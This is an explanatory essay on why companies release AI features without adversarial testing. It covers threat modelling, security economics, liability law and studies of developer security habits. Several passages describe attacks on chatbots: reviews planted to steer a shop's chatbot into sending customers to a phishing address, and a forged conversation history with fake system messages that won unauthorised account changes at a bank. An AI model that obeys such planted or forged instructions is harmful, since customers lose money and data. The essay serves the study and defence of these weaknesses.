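# Why adversarial testing of AI features is skipped under commercial pressure

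## What adversarial testing of an AI feature involves, and how often it is missing

Adversarial testing means trying to make a system fail or do harm, as a hostile or abusive user would. Banks and software companies have long paid people to attack their products before criminals do. An AI feature is any function of a product that relies on a generative model, which produces text, images or actions on request. Examples are a chatbot on a shop's website, an image editor inside a social network and an agent that fills in forms and buys things for its user. In recent years companies of every kind have added AI features to their products. They often release these features without adversarial testing, or they cut the testing short or disregard its findings.

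Red teaming is adversarial testing by a group assigned to play the attacker. It tends to come late because the group needs something to attack. Threat modelling can start earlier because it needs only a design. The team lists what is worth protecting, who might attack it and how, and what to do about each possibility. This review produces abuse cases, which are written descriptions of how someone could use the feature to cause harm. They are the counterpart of use cases, the short descriptions of legitimate tasks that developers normally build and test from.

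AI features are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that the model takes as an instruction. This is possible because a large language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents it has looked up as text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions to follow. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbot plugins on more than 10,000 websites, distinguishes two forms. In direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the chat. In indirect injection, the attacker puts it in a web page, a review or some other document that the model will read later, perhaps while serving another user.

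### A shop's chatbot that can issue refunds

Suppose an online shoe shop adds a chatbot to its website. The chatbot can look up orders, read the shop's product pages and issue refunds of up to £150 without asking a member of staff. The team that builds it writes three use cases:

- A customer gives an order number and asks when the parcel will arrive.
- A customer reports that a pair of boots came with a split sole, and gets the money back.
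- A customer asks whether a certain shoe runs small, and the chatbot answers from the product page and the reviews under it.

Each of these has a closely related abuse case. The order lookup, for example, can reveal where somebody lives. A man might enter the order number from his former partner's parcel, say he is collecting it for her and ask for the delivery address. To check for this, a tester signs in as one customer and tries to access another customer's order by asking outright, making up a story, posing as the courier or counting upwards from a known order number. The tester also reads the log of what the lookup function returned, because a model that has received an address may reveal it later in the conversation even if its first reply withheld it.

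A chatbot that can issue refunds is a target for theft. A customer with undamaged boots might claim that the sole has split, then that a manager approved the refund by phone, then that the shop's policy changed last week. A more skilled attacker might alter the data that the browser sends so that the conversation history includes an approval nobody gave. Testers therefore have to argue with the chatbot at length and forge its conversation history, checking each time whether a refund was paid.

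This kind of forgery works on real products. Daniels and Muneer (2026), in *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications*, describe how testers at Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, attacked a banking chatbot before it went live. The testers intercepted the chat history on its way back to the server and inserted fake "system" messages, which normally carry the developer's instructions. The model accepted the false history, and the testers could make unauthorised changes to accounts. They also found an ordinary web flaw that gave them control of the database server. Mandiant sells such tests and chose which example to publish, but the steps are described in enough detail to be useful.

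In the third abuse case, someone posts a review that praises the shoe and also instructs any AI system reading the page to tell customers to confirm their card details at a given web address. A customer who asks about sizing a week later could be sent to that address, and has no reason to distrust the shop's own chatbot. The testers plant such reviews in a private copy of the shop, ask the questions an ordinary customer would ask, and look for any change in the chatbot's answers or actions.

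Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a chatbot would pass the others. Kaya and colleagues found that strictly worded developer instructions could keep attackers from diverting a chatbot to unrelated work, such as writing code. The same instructions gave limited protection against attacks on the chatbot's tools, such as getting it to call one with details the attacker chose. A refund chatbot's refusal to write a poem therefore doesn't show that its tools are secure.

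### Why ordinary quality testing misses these cases

A quality tester at the shoe shop would check the three use cases, confirming that the delivery date is right, the refund arrives and the sizing advice matches the page. A chatbot could pass all of these checks and still fail every abuse case above, because nothing in it is broken in the usual sense. For example, the address lookup is working correctly when it gives the former partner the right address.

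Variation between runs makes adversarial testing harder. A conventional program usually does the same thing with the same input, so a passed test holds until somebody changes the code. With generative models, "no two runs are exactly alike", according to Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), a survey report by a company that sells AI security. Suppose the false story about a manager's approval wins a refund one time in fifty, and that attempts are independent. A tester who tries it once has a 98% chance of seeing a refusal. A tester who tries it twenty times still has a 67% chance of seeing only refusals (0.98 to the power of 20). A fraudster with a script that tries it 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one refund. A tester needs about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of catching this weakness, using just one wording of one abuse case.

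A chatbot may also take in text written by strangers. Of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined, 15 could collect a website's content for the chatbot to use, and they did not separate the shop's own product descriptions from reviews anyone could post. About 13% of the online shops in their random sample had already exposed their chatbots to such text. Those chatbots' input includes whatever people post after launch, which no list of expected questions can cover.

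### What "skipped" can mean

People who say that a company skipped adversarial testing may mean any of five things. These five have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

1. No test. Nobody at the shop tried to misuse the chatbot before launch.
2. Test cut short. The shop planned two weeks of attacks and allowed three days, because the launch date would not move.
3. Result overruled. Testers obtained refunds they were not owed and advised a delay, and a manager released the chatbot anyway.
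4. Obvious abuse left out of scope. Testers spent the full two weeks on whether the chatbot would swear or give medical advice, and nobody asked them to go after the refunds.
5. Known risk accepted. Managers agreed that a planted review might mislead the chatbot, judged the likely loss bearable and launched. The risk that remains at release, and that the company knows remains, is the residual risk.

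Overruling a result is hard to tell apart from accepting a risk, since in both cases somebody in charge knew of the weakness. Someone who accepts a risk takes the finding as true and weighs it, while someone who overrules a result sets it aside, and outsiders can seldom see which happened. Accepting a risk may be the right decision. Every product ships with some, and a company whose feature reads strangers' text can hardly avoid it while prompt injection has no complete defence. But the people who accept a risk are often not the people who bear it. In the case of the planted review, the shop's managers decide whether to accept the risk that customers' card details will be stolen.

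### How common the gap is

Nobody has counted how many AI features are released without adversarial testing. A few surveys cover related questions, but their results differ widely.

The most hopeful figure comes from the World Economic Forum's annual cybersecurity survey. *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the share of organisations that assess the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in the 2025 edition to 64% in the 2026 edition. The 64% consists of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that do so only once. Roughly a third had no process.

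Some of that rise may come from a change in who answered. The later edition had 804 qualified respondents from 92 countries, against 321 for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), and the survey did not follow the same people from one year to the next. The question was also broad. It asked whether the respondent's organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them", and a form for the supplier to fill in would count as a process. A company could also truthfully answer yes because it vets the office software it buys, even if it released its own chatbot without adversarial testing.

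The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a British government survey with fieldwork in the same autumn, found a much lower figure. Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses. Among those that used AI, were adopting it or were considering it, 24% had security practices to manage its risks, another 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no such plans. Both surveys may be accurate about the people they reached. About two in five of the Forum's respondents were chief information security officers, a post that very small firms do not have, while more than half of the businesses in the British sample had fewer than ten employees. The British figure also includes businesses that had not yet adopted any AI.

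Neither survey asked about adversarial testing by name, but a survey by Applause, which sells software testing, did. In Applause's *State of Digital Quality in AI* (2025), 32.5% of 619 respondents said they used adversarial testing or red teaming on AI products, compared with 51.5% for usability testing, the most common technique. Applause's press release (2025) gave a total of over 4,400 participants, but that total includes consumers, who had no AI product to test. ITPro's *Red teaming comes to the fore as devs tackle AI application flaws* reported the figure as a third of organisations rather than a third of respondents.

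Applause was more careful in *A Snapshot of the State of Digital Quality in AI* (2025), a blog post on the same data. It explained that it had recruited respondents from its tester community, customers, sales prospects and social media followers. It said it could not tell why the figure was so low, but noted that some respondents may have been building tools for internal use, where the danger seems smaller, and that large and small organisations may differ.

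Applause's *The State of Digital Quality in Testing AI 2026* (2026) reported that 39% of teams used human-led red teaming and 23% used automated red teaming. Some teams probably do both, so the share doing either is probably below 62%. Applause also noted that some teams leave red teaming to the feature's original developers, who are then testing their own work. However, the budget figures do not suggest simple neglect. Of 1,097 respondents, 29.6% said their budget for testing AI had grown faster than their budget for developing it, while 22.9% said the reverse. About one in ten had no dedicated testing budget.

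All these figures come from people's reports about their own workplaces. A developer who ticks "red teaming" may mean a month's work by outside specialists or an afternoon of asking hostile questions. A security chief may not know what the product teams did, which is one reason researchers have also interviewed those teams. A more serious problem is that a yes-or-no question can detect only the complete absence of a test. A company that cut its test short, overruled the result or left the refunds out of scope would still truthfully answer yes.

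Vendor funding adds a bias whose direction is hard to guess. A company that sells testing benefits if its survey finds that few teams test, and it writes the questions. But the people it can reach probably care about testing more than most. Lakera, which had 183 usable responses, warned that its respondents may be unusually security-conscious. If the same is true of Applause's respondents, the true share of teams that test adversarially could be lower than a third.

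Published documents provide a check that does not depend on anyone's memory. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews the public record, as of 31 December 2025, on 30 prominent AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user with limited supervision. Most of its authors are university researchers, and part of the funding came from MATS Research, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had a safety document about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other developers at best pointed to tests of the underlying model, which leave out a good deal because a model that behaves well in conversation may behave differently when it can take actions such as issuing refunds.

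An empty entry in the index does not prove that a company ran no tests. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they had confirmed there was none, and they warned that a search of public sources may miss internal evaluations. In one of their cases, HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Companies with good results had an easy chance to mention them, so silence is some evidence that a company had none to report, though legal caution and busy staff may explain much of it.

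Researchers can check products directly for weaknesses that are visible from outside. Eight of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied, in use on some 8,000 websites, accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking whether anyone had altered it. Mandiant's testers used the same weakness against the bank. Forging the history made an attacker three to eight times as likely to get the chatbot to misbehave. A competent adversarial tester would probably have found the flaw quickly, but we can't tell from the measurements whether the plugin makers never looked or knew about it and released anyway. When the researchers reported the flaw, the maker of the most widely adopted plugin fixed it, but many of the others remained vulnerable.

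## Why releasing first and fixing later can pay

A company that releases an AI feature without adversarial testing may be making a sensible business decision. Testing costs money and delays the release by weeks, before the feature has earned anything. The harm it would have prevented comes later, if at all, and part of it falls on customers or strangers. Economists worked this out for ordinary software long before anyone sold generative models. Most of their reasoning also applies to AI features, but the part about fixing problems later applies poorly.

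### Why insecure software can win a market

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings do. One is the incentive to release early. Many information products become more valuable to each user as more people use them (a network effect). Software is also expensive to write but almost free to copy, and customers who have built their work around one product find it hard to switch. Markets with these features tend to end up with one dominant firm, so a company that arrives late with a secure product may find that a competitor already has the customers. Anderson described the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and thought it perfectly rational in many such markets.

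Security can make a young product less attractive. A platform needs outside developers to write programs for it, and strict access controls make their work harder. Anderson gives this as the reason Microsoft shipped Windows 95 with so little security.

Buyers seldom correct this, because they can't see how secure a product is. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so buyers learn to expect a bad car and the price falls to $1,000. A shop choosing a chatbot plugin faces a similar problem. It can compare prices and judge how fluent the answers are, but it can't easily tell whether the plugin accepts a forged conversation history. Outside evaluation is the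 usual remedy, but in the half-dozen or so disputed cases Anderson had worked on, it had failed when the vendor paid, because vendors could choose the most lenient evaluator.

The last part of the argument concerns who bears the loss, and Anderson supported it with evidence from disputes over cash machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, who found it almost impossible to meet. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered widespread fraud, while American banks had much less fraud despite spending less on security. The countries differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that moving a loss onto the party that can prevent it changes how that party behaves.

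How much of this applies to an AI feature depends on the product. The maker of a general assistant or an AI browser may hope to become everybody's default, so launching a few weeks earlier could matter. A shoe shop gains no such advantage by launching its chatbot three weeks before a competitor. If the shop skips the tests, it is more likely to be unaware of the risk, or to expect somebody else to bear the harm, than to be racing to dominate the market.

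### Patching and the timing of release

Anderson's argument explains why firms rush to release. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) adds a formal model of how a software firm chooses when to release a product and how much to invest in repairing it afterwards. The cost of a patch is mostly fixed, because the firm writes it once and can copy it to every user for almost nothing. A fix that costs $1m to write costs $100 per user if the product has 10,000 users, but ten cents per user if it has 10 million. The larger the market, the more it pays to release early with more bugs and patch later. A carmaker that recalls a model, by contrast, has to repair every car, and in the paper's comparison market size doesn't affect the quality of a physical good.

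In the model, a monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, although people often cite this reasoning to show that software companies release too early for the public's good. Users as a group would be better off getting a buggier version sooner. A monopolist keeps its price up by selling to fewer people than would be socially best, so it has fewer users over whom to spread the cost of patching and more reason to fix bugs before release.

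In an earlier version of the paper, Arora and colleagues (2003) added a second firm to the model and found that the firm offering customers the greater value always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, and it compensates by spending more on patches. Most AI companies have rivals, so this version is closer to their situation.

These results come from a mathematical model, not from a record of actual launches. They also can't settle whether releasing first is worthwhile when the flaws harm strangers. People with a buggy word processor can at least use it while they wait for fixes, but a woman whose address the shoe shop's chatbot gives to her former partner gains nothing from its early release.

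### When a test pays for the company

A short inequality brings the pieces together. A company that thinks only of its own profit will run an adversarial test if

d × p × s × L > m × T + c

The left side is the company's expected savings, and the right side is the cost of the test. The figures below are illustrative and don't describe a real company.

- d is the share of the risk that the test would remove, here 0.6.
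- p is the chance of a serious incident without the test, here 0.1.
- s is the share of the loss that the company itself would bear, here 0.2.
- L is the total loss to everybody if the incident happens, here $50m.
- m is the profit the company gives up for each week of delay, here $0.3m.
- T is the length of the delay, here three weeks.
- c is the direct cost of the test, here $0.2m.

The company expects the test to save it 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 × $50m, or $0.6m. The test costs 3 × $0.3m + $0.2m, or $1.1m, so the company skips it. For society, the test would prevent $3m of expected loss, far more than it costs. If the company bore 40% of the loss instead of 20%, it would save $1.2m and would run the test. It would break even at about 37%.

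Most of the cost in this example is delay. The testers' bill is only $0.2m, and the company would pay it if testing didn't delay the launch. This helps to explain why companies cut tests short. Suppose one week of testing would remove 45% of the risk and add $0.1m in testers' fees. The company would run this short test because it would save $0.45m and cost $0.4m, including the delay. Two more weeks would save the company only another $0.15m and cost another $0.7m. The full test would still be narrowly worthwhile for society, because the extra weeks would prevent a further $0.75m of expected loss.

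The inequality is incomplete, partly because nobody at the company knows p before launch. Adversarial testing is one of the few ways to learn about it. A manager who has never seen an attack on a chatbot may assume p is close to zero and skip a test that would have paid for itself.

### How much security is worth buying

Real companies can also choose how much to spend, and Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, produced the best-known answer to that question. In their model a firm faces a threat with probability t. An attack succeeds with probability v if the firm spends nothing more on security, and a success costs the firm λ. Its expected loss is therefore v × t × λ. Spending an amount z lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), and the firm's net benefit is

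(v − S(z, v)) × t × λ − z

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb solved this for two families of curves relating spending to risk, S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how well security spending works. In both families, the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss and is usually well below that. In the simplest member of the first family, where β is 1, the maximum is 25%.

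In the second family, when v is close to 1 (almost every attack succeeds), extra spending barely lowers the risk, so the firm does best to spend little or nothing. A company could therefore rationally spend its security budget on moderately weak features and none of it on the weakest one.

In the example above, the company's own expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × $50m, or $1m, so the bound would justify spending at most $0.37m on testing. The expected loss to everyone is $5m, which would justify spending up to about $1.84m. The test costs $1.1m, which is above the first limit but well below the second.

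But the 37% bound does not always hold. At a share of 40%, the company in the example is right to spend $1.1m against an expected loss of $2m, which is 55%. The bound fails here because the test is all or nothing, whereas Gordon and Loeb assumed that every extra dollar buys a little more safety. They left open whether 37% held for every curve that met their conditions. Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) that it does not. He constructed curves that met the conditions but for which the best investment comes close to 50% of the expected loss, and by relaxing one technical condition he brought it close to 100%. He also pointed out that there was no reason to think either of Gordon and Loeb's original families of curves described any real defence.

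The model's other assumptions matter more for AI features. Gordon and Loeb assume a firm that is indifferent to risk, faces a single threat and makes one decision at one moment, so their model leaves out the advantage of being first. They also exclude catastrophic losses. Because λ covers only the firm's own loss, a manager who uses the 37% rule to limit a testing budget leaves out losses to customers and strangers.

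### How much of the loss reaches the company

Whether the inequality holds depends on s, which nobody has measured directly. Share prices give one indirect measure. An event study compares a company's share price around a piece of news with the price that wider market movements would predict. Song, Deng and Wang (2024) used this method in *Are companies better off with AI?* to study 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The companies lost value, with larger losses for small firms and for more recent failures. Inaccurate output hurt the share price most, followed by safety failures, privacy breaches and unfairness.

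*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger figure, an average short-term loss of 21% for American financial companies. The study covered five firms, so one bad case could account for most of the average, which makes it a poor guide to what a typical company should expect.

Even a precise share-price figure would supply only one of the two quantities needed to calculate the share s. It reflects what investors expect an incident to cost the company, including fines and lost customers. The calculation also needs the total of everyone else's losses, which the event studies didn't add up.

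Company filings show more clearly which harms affect the company itself. American rules require listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so a harm that a company expects to pay for should appear in its filings. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to filings that the companies involved had made before and afterwards. The filings named the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures (errors, breakdowns and successful attacks), but for 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The gap also appeared within single companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, so it isn't simply a difference between candid and secretive firms.

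Fraud illustrates why companies may skip adversarial testing. For 42% of the incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation, the risk type appeared nowhere in the filings. In most of these, somebody misused the system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The victims bore the loss and the company lost little, partly because American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

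Allmendinger and colleagues saw only what companies disclosed, so they could not tell whether an unmentioned harm cost the company nothing or led to costs it did not report. An incident that would ruin a small firm may also be too minor for Amazon or Apple to mention. The sample excluded private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Still, the pattern fits Anderson's account, and the gap is too wide for careless drafting to explain.

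Some tests may leave out obvious abuse because the company's share of the loss differs from one harm to the next. If a shop's chatbot swears at a customer and the screenshot spreads, the shop bears nearly all of the damage. But a customer who hands over her card details because of a planted review may bear most of the loss with her bank, and the shop may never hear about it. A manager who tells testers to look for whatever would hurt the shop will have them test for swearing and may leave out planted reviews.

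### Where a patch comes too late

Releasing first and fixing later pays only if a patch can undo the problem at a tolerable cost, and with AI features it often can't. The case for fixing later still looks especially strong for these features because most run on the company's own servers, so the company can change a developer instruction in the afternoon and update every user by evening.

A later fix cannot undo some kinds of harm. If a chatbot gives a stalker someone's address, the company can stop it from revealing addresses in future, but the stalker still has that one. Nor can a fix remove every copy of sexualised images of real people, such as those made with xAI's Grok, once other users have copied them. In the sell-first model, a firm saves money by letting early users find the bugs, but with bugs like these, someone is harmed each time one is found.

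Other weaknesses, prompt injection above all, have no patch, so "later" never arrives.

Patching also depends on defenders finding the same holes that attackers find, and Anderson gave a reason to doubt that they can. Suppose that a large program has a million bugs, and that finding any particular one takes a billion hours of testing on average. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's. (Anderson gave these figures as 100,000 and 10%, which do not follow from his assumptions, but his argument still holds.) A request to a chatbot can be phrased in far more than a million ways.

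This is a problem for testing as well as patching, because it limits how much risk any test can remove. One solution Anderson saw was to keep the security-critical part of a system small enough to check thoroughly. For the shoe shop, that would mean putting the refund rules in ordinary code that the chatbot cannot override. An early test is useful partly because it can show the need for such a redesign while the redesign is still cheap.

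### Strict liability as a way to raise the company's share

If companies skip tests because s is low, a law could raise s. In 2026 that idea became central to American debate about AI. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm it causes even if it was not negligent and meant no harm. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) compared this to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is liable for anyone the tiger hurts, whatever precautions the owner took. In *‘Strict liability’*, Deven Desai of the Georgia Institute of Technology argued that the doctrine would move risk from the public to the companies seeking fortunes from AI. Senators from both parties have pressed for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

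Courts can raise s without a new statute. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) described a German ruling in June that made Google liable for the AI summaries above its search results. The court rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves.

Some evidence suggests that large payments change behaviour. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650m privacy settlement in Illinois, as Allmendinger and colleagues noted. The timing doesn't prove that the settlement caused the shutdown, and the shutdown came after the harm. A strict liability rule would have to work before launch, by making managers expect the company to pay for any harm.

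In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists reasons why liability alone can leave companies too careless, and most of them fit into the inequality. A company cannot pay out more than it has. If a start-up with $5m in assets causes a $50m loss, its share is at most 10%, whatever the law provides. A company that hopes for a government bailout also expects to bear less of the loss. Overconfident founders underestimate p. A race for market share raises m, and if each week of delay cost $0.9m instead of $0.3m, the company in the example would have to bear about 97% of the loss before it would choose to test. Trout proposes requiring the few largest AI developers to insure against catastrophic losses, with insurers checking how carefully the developers behave. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risk, acknowledges that insurance can also make the insured more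 careless.

In the model in *Patching the Cloud* (2015), a vendor that runs software on its own servers does best to release earlier, with more defects, and to patch a smaller proportion of them than a vendor that sells copies, even though the hosting vendor bears more of the cost of defects. Hosting also makes the vendor's business more profitable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of raising the vendor's share of defect costs. It does mean that a vendor that bears more of those costs won't necessarily release later.

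Kahn suggested that strict liability could have the side effect of curtailing open-source AI, whose developers cannot control what people do with a model after giving it away. Kahn added that strict liability might also push AI companies into their customers' markets, presumably because a company that must pay for every misuse of its model would rather run the final product itself.

Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports liability but objects to using it as a reason to do without regulation. The evidence on filings gives that objection some support. Strict liability removes the need to prove negligence, but somebody still has to sue. A customer who has lost $3,000 to a planted review may never learn that the shop's chatbot sent her to the thief, and disinformation that misleads a whole country rarely gives any one person a legal claim. For harms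 like these, Allmendinger and colleagues look to public authorities that can impose fines. The EU's AI Act, for example, allows fines of up to €35m or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the practices it prohibits.

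## Why software developers seldom look for attacks unless asked

Developers know the features they build better than anyone, but they rarely try to break them first. A company's incentives can explain why a manager cuts an adversarial test short, but they don't explain this. Developers may lack the skill to think like an attacker, or they may have it but nobody asks them to use it or rewards them for doing so. A company choosing a remedy needs to know which, because training does little for people who already know what to do. Most of the evidence comes from studies of ordinary software, in which researchers gave two groups the same task and asked only one to make its software secure.

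### Storing passwords

If a website stores its users' passwords as plain text, anyone who steals the database can read them all. The standard defence is to store a hash, a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly turn back into the password. A careful developer also adds a salt, some random text that differs for each user, so that an attacker has to crack the passwords one at a time. With free software libraries, a developer can do all this in a few lines of code.

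In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) paid 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn €100 each and gave them a working day to write the registration function for a university social network. They told ten to store the passwords securely and told the rest that the study was about the usability of certain Java programming frameworks. None of the students in the second group protected the passwords at all. Of the ten told to store them securely, seven at least hashed the passwords, and four reached six points on a seven-point scale, which the researchers counted as good practice.

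Ignorance alone can't explain this. In interviews afterwards, nine of the ten students without the instruction showed at least a basic understanding of hashing. Eight of the ten said that the task hadn't required security or that they hadn't known it did. One said he would have thought of something if he had been working for a security company, "because they would have minded". The students who succeeded didn't always understand what they were doing, either. One who had the instruction could explain neither hashing nor salting, yet scored six points because he used a ready-made function in his framework, although his registration page didn't work.

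The researchers later repeated the task with 20 more students. Across all 40, none of the 20 without the instruction stored passwords securely, while 12 of the 20 with it achieved some level of security. But 15 of the 28 who failed said they would have done better for a real employer.

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested that claim in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*. They posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired 43 programmers through Freelancer.com to finish the registration code for a sports photo site. They left one freelancer out of their statistics because he suspected a study. The table compares the other freelancers' first submissions with the work of the original 20 students. "Good practice" again means at least six points out of seven.

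| | No request for security | Request for security |
|---|---|---|
| Students, any hashing | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Students, good practice | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Freelancers, any hashing | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Freelancers, good practice | 2 of 21 | 5 of 21 |

The freelancers thought they were working for a real company, yet most left the passwords exposed unless the client asked for security. Asking more than tripled the number who hashed the passwords, but it had much less effect on how well they did it. Five freelancers who were asked stored the passwords well, compared with two who weren't, a difference that chance could easily produce. Several of those who hashed used MD5, a method that experts had long considered broken. Eight others, four in each group, confused hashing with Base64, which only rewrites text in a different set of characters and which anyone can reverse. One of them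 told the researchers that "It is very tough to decrypt".

So the request had a large effect on whether people tried to protect the passwords, and skill then limited how well they did it.

The freelancers also treated security as extra work. When the job offer mentioned it, 11 of 31 programmers accepted at €100, compared with 12 of 18 when it didn't. At €200 the two acceptance rates were much closer (14 of 20 and 11 of 14). The researchers then asked 18 freelancers who had delivered plain-text passwords to store them securely. Twelve then hashed the passwords, and the median time for the extra work was a little over three hours. One replied, "Sure, it's a piece of cake", and added MD5 in ten minutes. Another asked for €20 more and wanted to know where the requirements mentioned encryption. The extra work costs little compared with a stolen password database, but the client has to know to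 ask for it.

Naiakshina (2020) reports in *Don't Blame Developers!* that 36 company developers produced significantly more secure solutions than the students, but asking the developers for security still made a significant difference.

### Reviewing somebody else's code

Many companies use code review, in which a second developer reads each change before it goes into the product, to help catch flaws. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested how often reviewers catch them. Their 150 participants, 71% of whom had at least three years of professional experience, reviewed 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The researchers had planted two flaws in the code. It hashed passwords with MD5, and it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a certain database error occurred.

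Some participants received no instruction about security. Others learned that the researchers were interested in security problems, and some of these also received a checklist. It had either 22 questions, as a realistic general checklist might, or seven questions that were all relevant to this code.

| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
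| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

Braz and colleagues report that the request increased the chance of finding a flaw eightfold. That figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the change for one flaw and understates it for the other. The share of developers who detected MD5 roughly tripled. The share who detected the logged password rose about fifteenfold, but only one person found it without being asked.

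Neither checklist produced a statistically detectable improvement over the request alone. With groups of about 40, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but the result suggests that most of the gain came from directing reviewers' attention to security. A checklist also can't supply the knowledge needed to answer its questions. One participant who had a checklist but didn't flag MD5 explained, "I wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable".

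The reasons participants gave for missing the flaws help to separate attention from knowledge. Among reviewers with no security instruction, the most common reason for missing the logged password was that they were concentrating on something else, such as the structure of the code (nine mentions, against four for lack of knowledge). Only one reviewer with the plain request gave that reason. With MD5, lack of knowledge was the leading reason in both groups. A wish to look good probably doesn't explain these answers, because "I didn't know" is hardly more flattering than "I wasn't looking". The pattern also fits the flaws, since anyone can see that a password shouldn't be in a log file, while recognising MD5 as a problem takes specific knowledge.

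Three of the reviewers who were given no security instruction and missed MD5 said that finding it wasn't their responsibility. One assumed that a separate security assessment would follow. Some of the Bonn students similarly expected that in a real company a supervisor or a security expert would check for such things. If everyone on a team assumes this, many people can work on a product without any of them looking for attacks.

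### Work that nobody sees

The registration page looks and works the same to a client whether or not the stored passwords are hashed. At the shoe shop, a manager can watch the chatbot refund a customer with a split sole, but cannot see whether it would refuse a thief. Developers earn credit for work that other people notice, and a missing defence is easy to overlook until somebody exploits it.

Assal and Chiasson (2018), in *Security in the Software Development Lifecycle*, interviewed industry developers about their actual security practices. Braz and colleagues cite those interviews among several studies in which developers prioritized visible functions or easily counted work, such as closing bug reports. Managers can encourage these priorities. For *Ethnographic Study of Secure Software Development Processes in a Real Company*, University of South Florida researchers worked at software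 companies as developers and security analysts. They found that management often valued developers' productivity over their ability to build secure software, and that the developers had no security training.

The evidence on whether developers care about security is mixed, as Braz and colleagues point out, and some of it suggests that they care more about security than about other kinds of reliability. Assal and Chiasson (2019) followed their interviews with a survey, reported in *Think secure from the beginning*, and concluded that developers were largely motivated but often lacked support from their organisations. The survey relied on self-reports, and few people would tell a researcher that they don't care about security. Thirty of the freelancers said that they store passwords securely even without an instruction, but 14 of those 30 had just handed in a first version that didn't store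 them securely.

A request from above may also have limited effect. *Motivations and Amotivations for Software Security* (Assal and Chiasson, 2018), another interview study, found that self-motivated developers had better attitudes towards security than those responding to outside pressure. This is compatible with the experiments, which measured what people did within hours or days of a single request, but it raises the question of whether the effect of a request lasts.

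In 2017, Andreas Poller and colleagues followed an agile software group, one that plans its work in short cycles, after a security audit of its product and training for its developers. The audit and training made no lasting change to how the group worked. This was probably because an agile group works through a list of features, and security was not a visible feature that anyone had to deliver. Ignorance explains the relapse less well, since the developers had heard about the weaknesses in their product and learned how to avoid them. Another group might have behaved differently, but the result suggests that a company needs to keep asking for security. That is part of the reasoning behind security champions, developers who work part-time on promoting security in their own team.

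### What attackers have learned to notice

Skill also matters. When Braz and colleagues asked reviewers to look for security problems, more than half still missed a password going into a log file. *Hackers vs. Testers*, a 2018 paper by Daniel Votipka and colleagues, examines what besides diligence makes people good at finding such flaws. It draws on interviews with hackers, who search other people's software for vulnerabilities, and testers, who check software before release. The two groups followed broadly similar steps, but the hackers got different results, largely because they had more experience of vulnerabilities and so recognised more of them.

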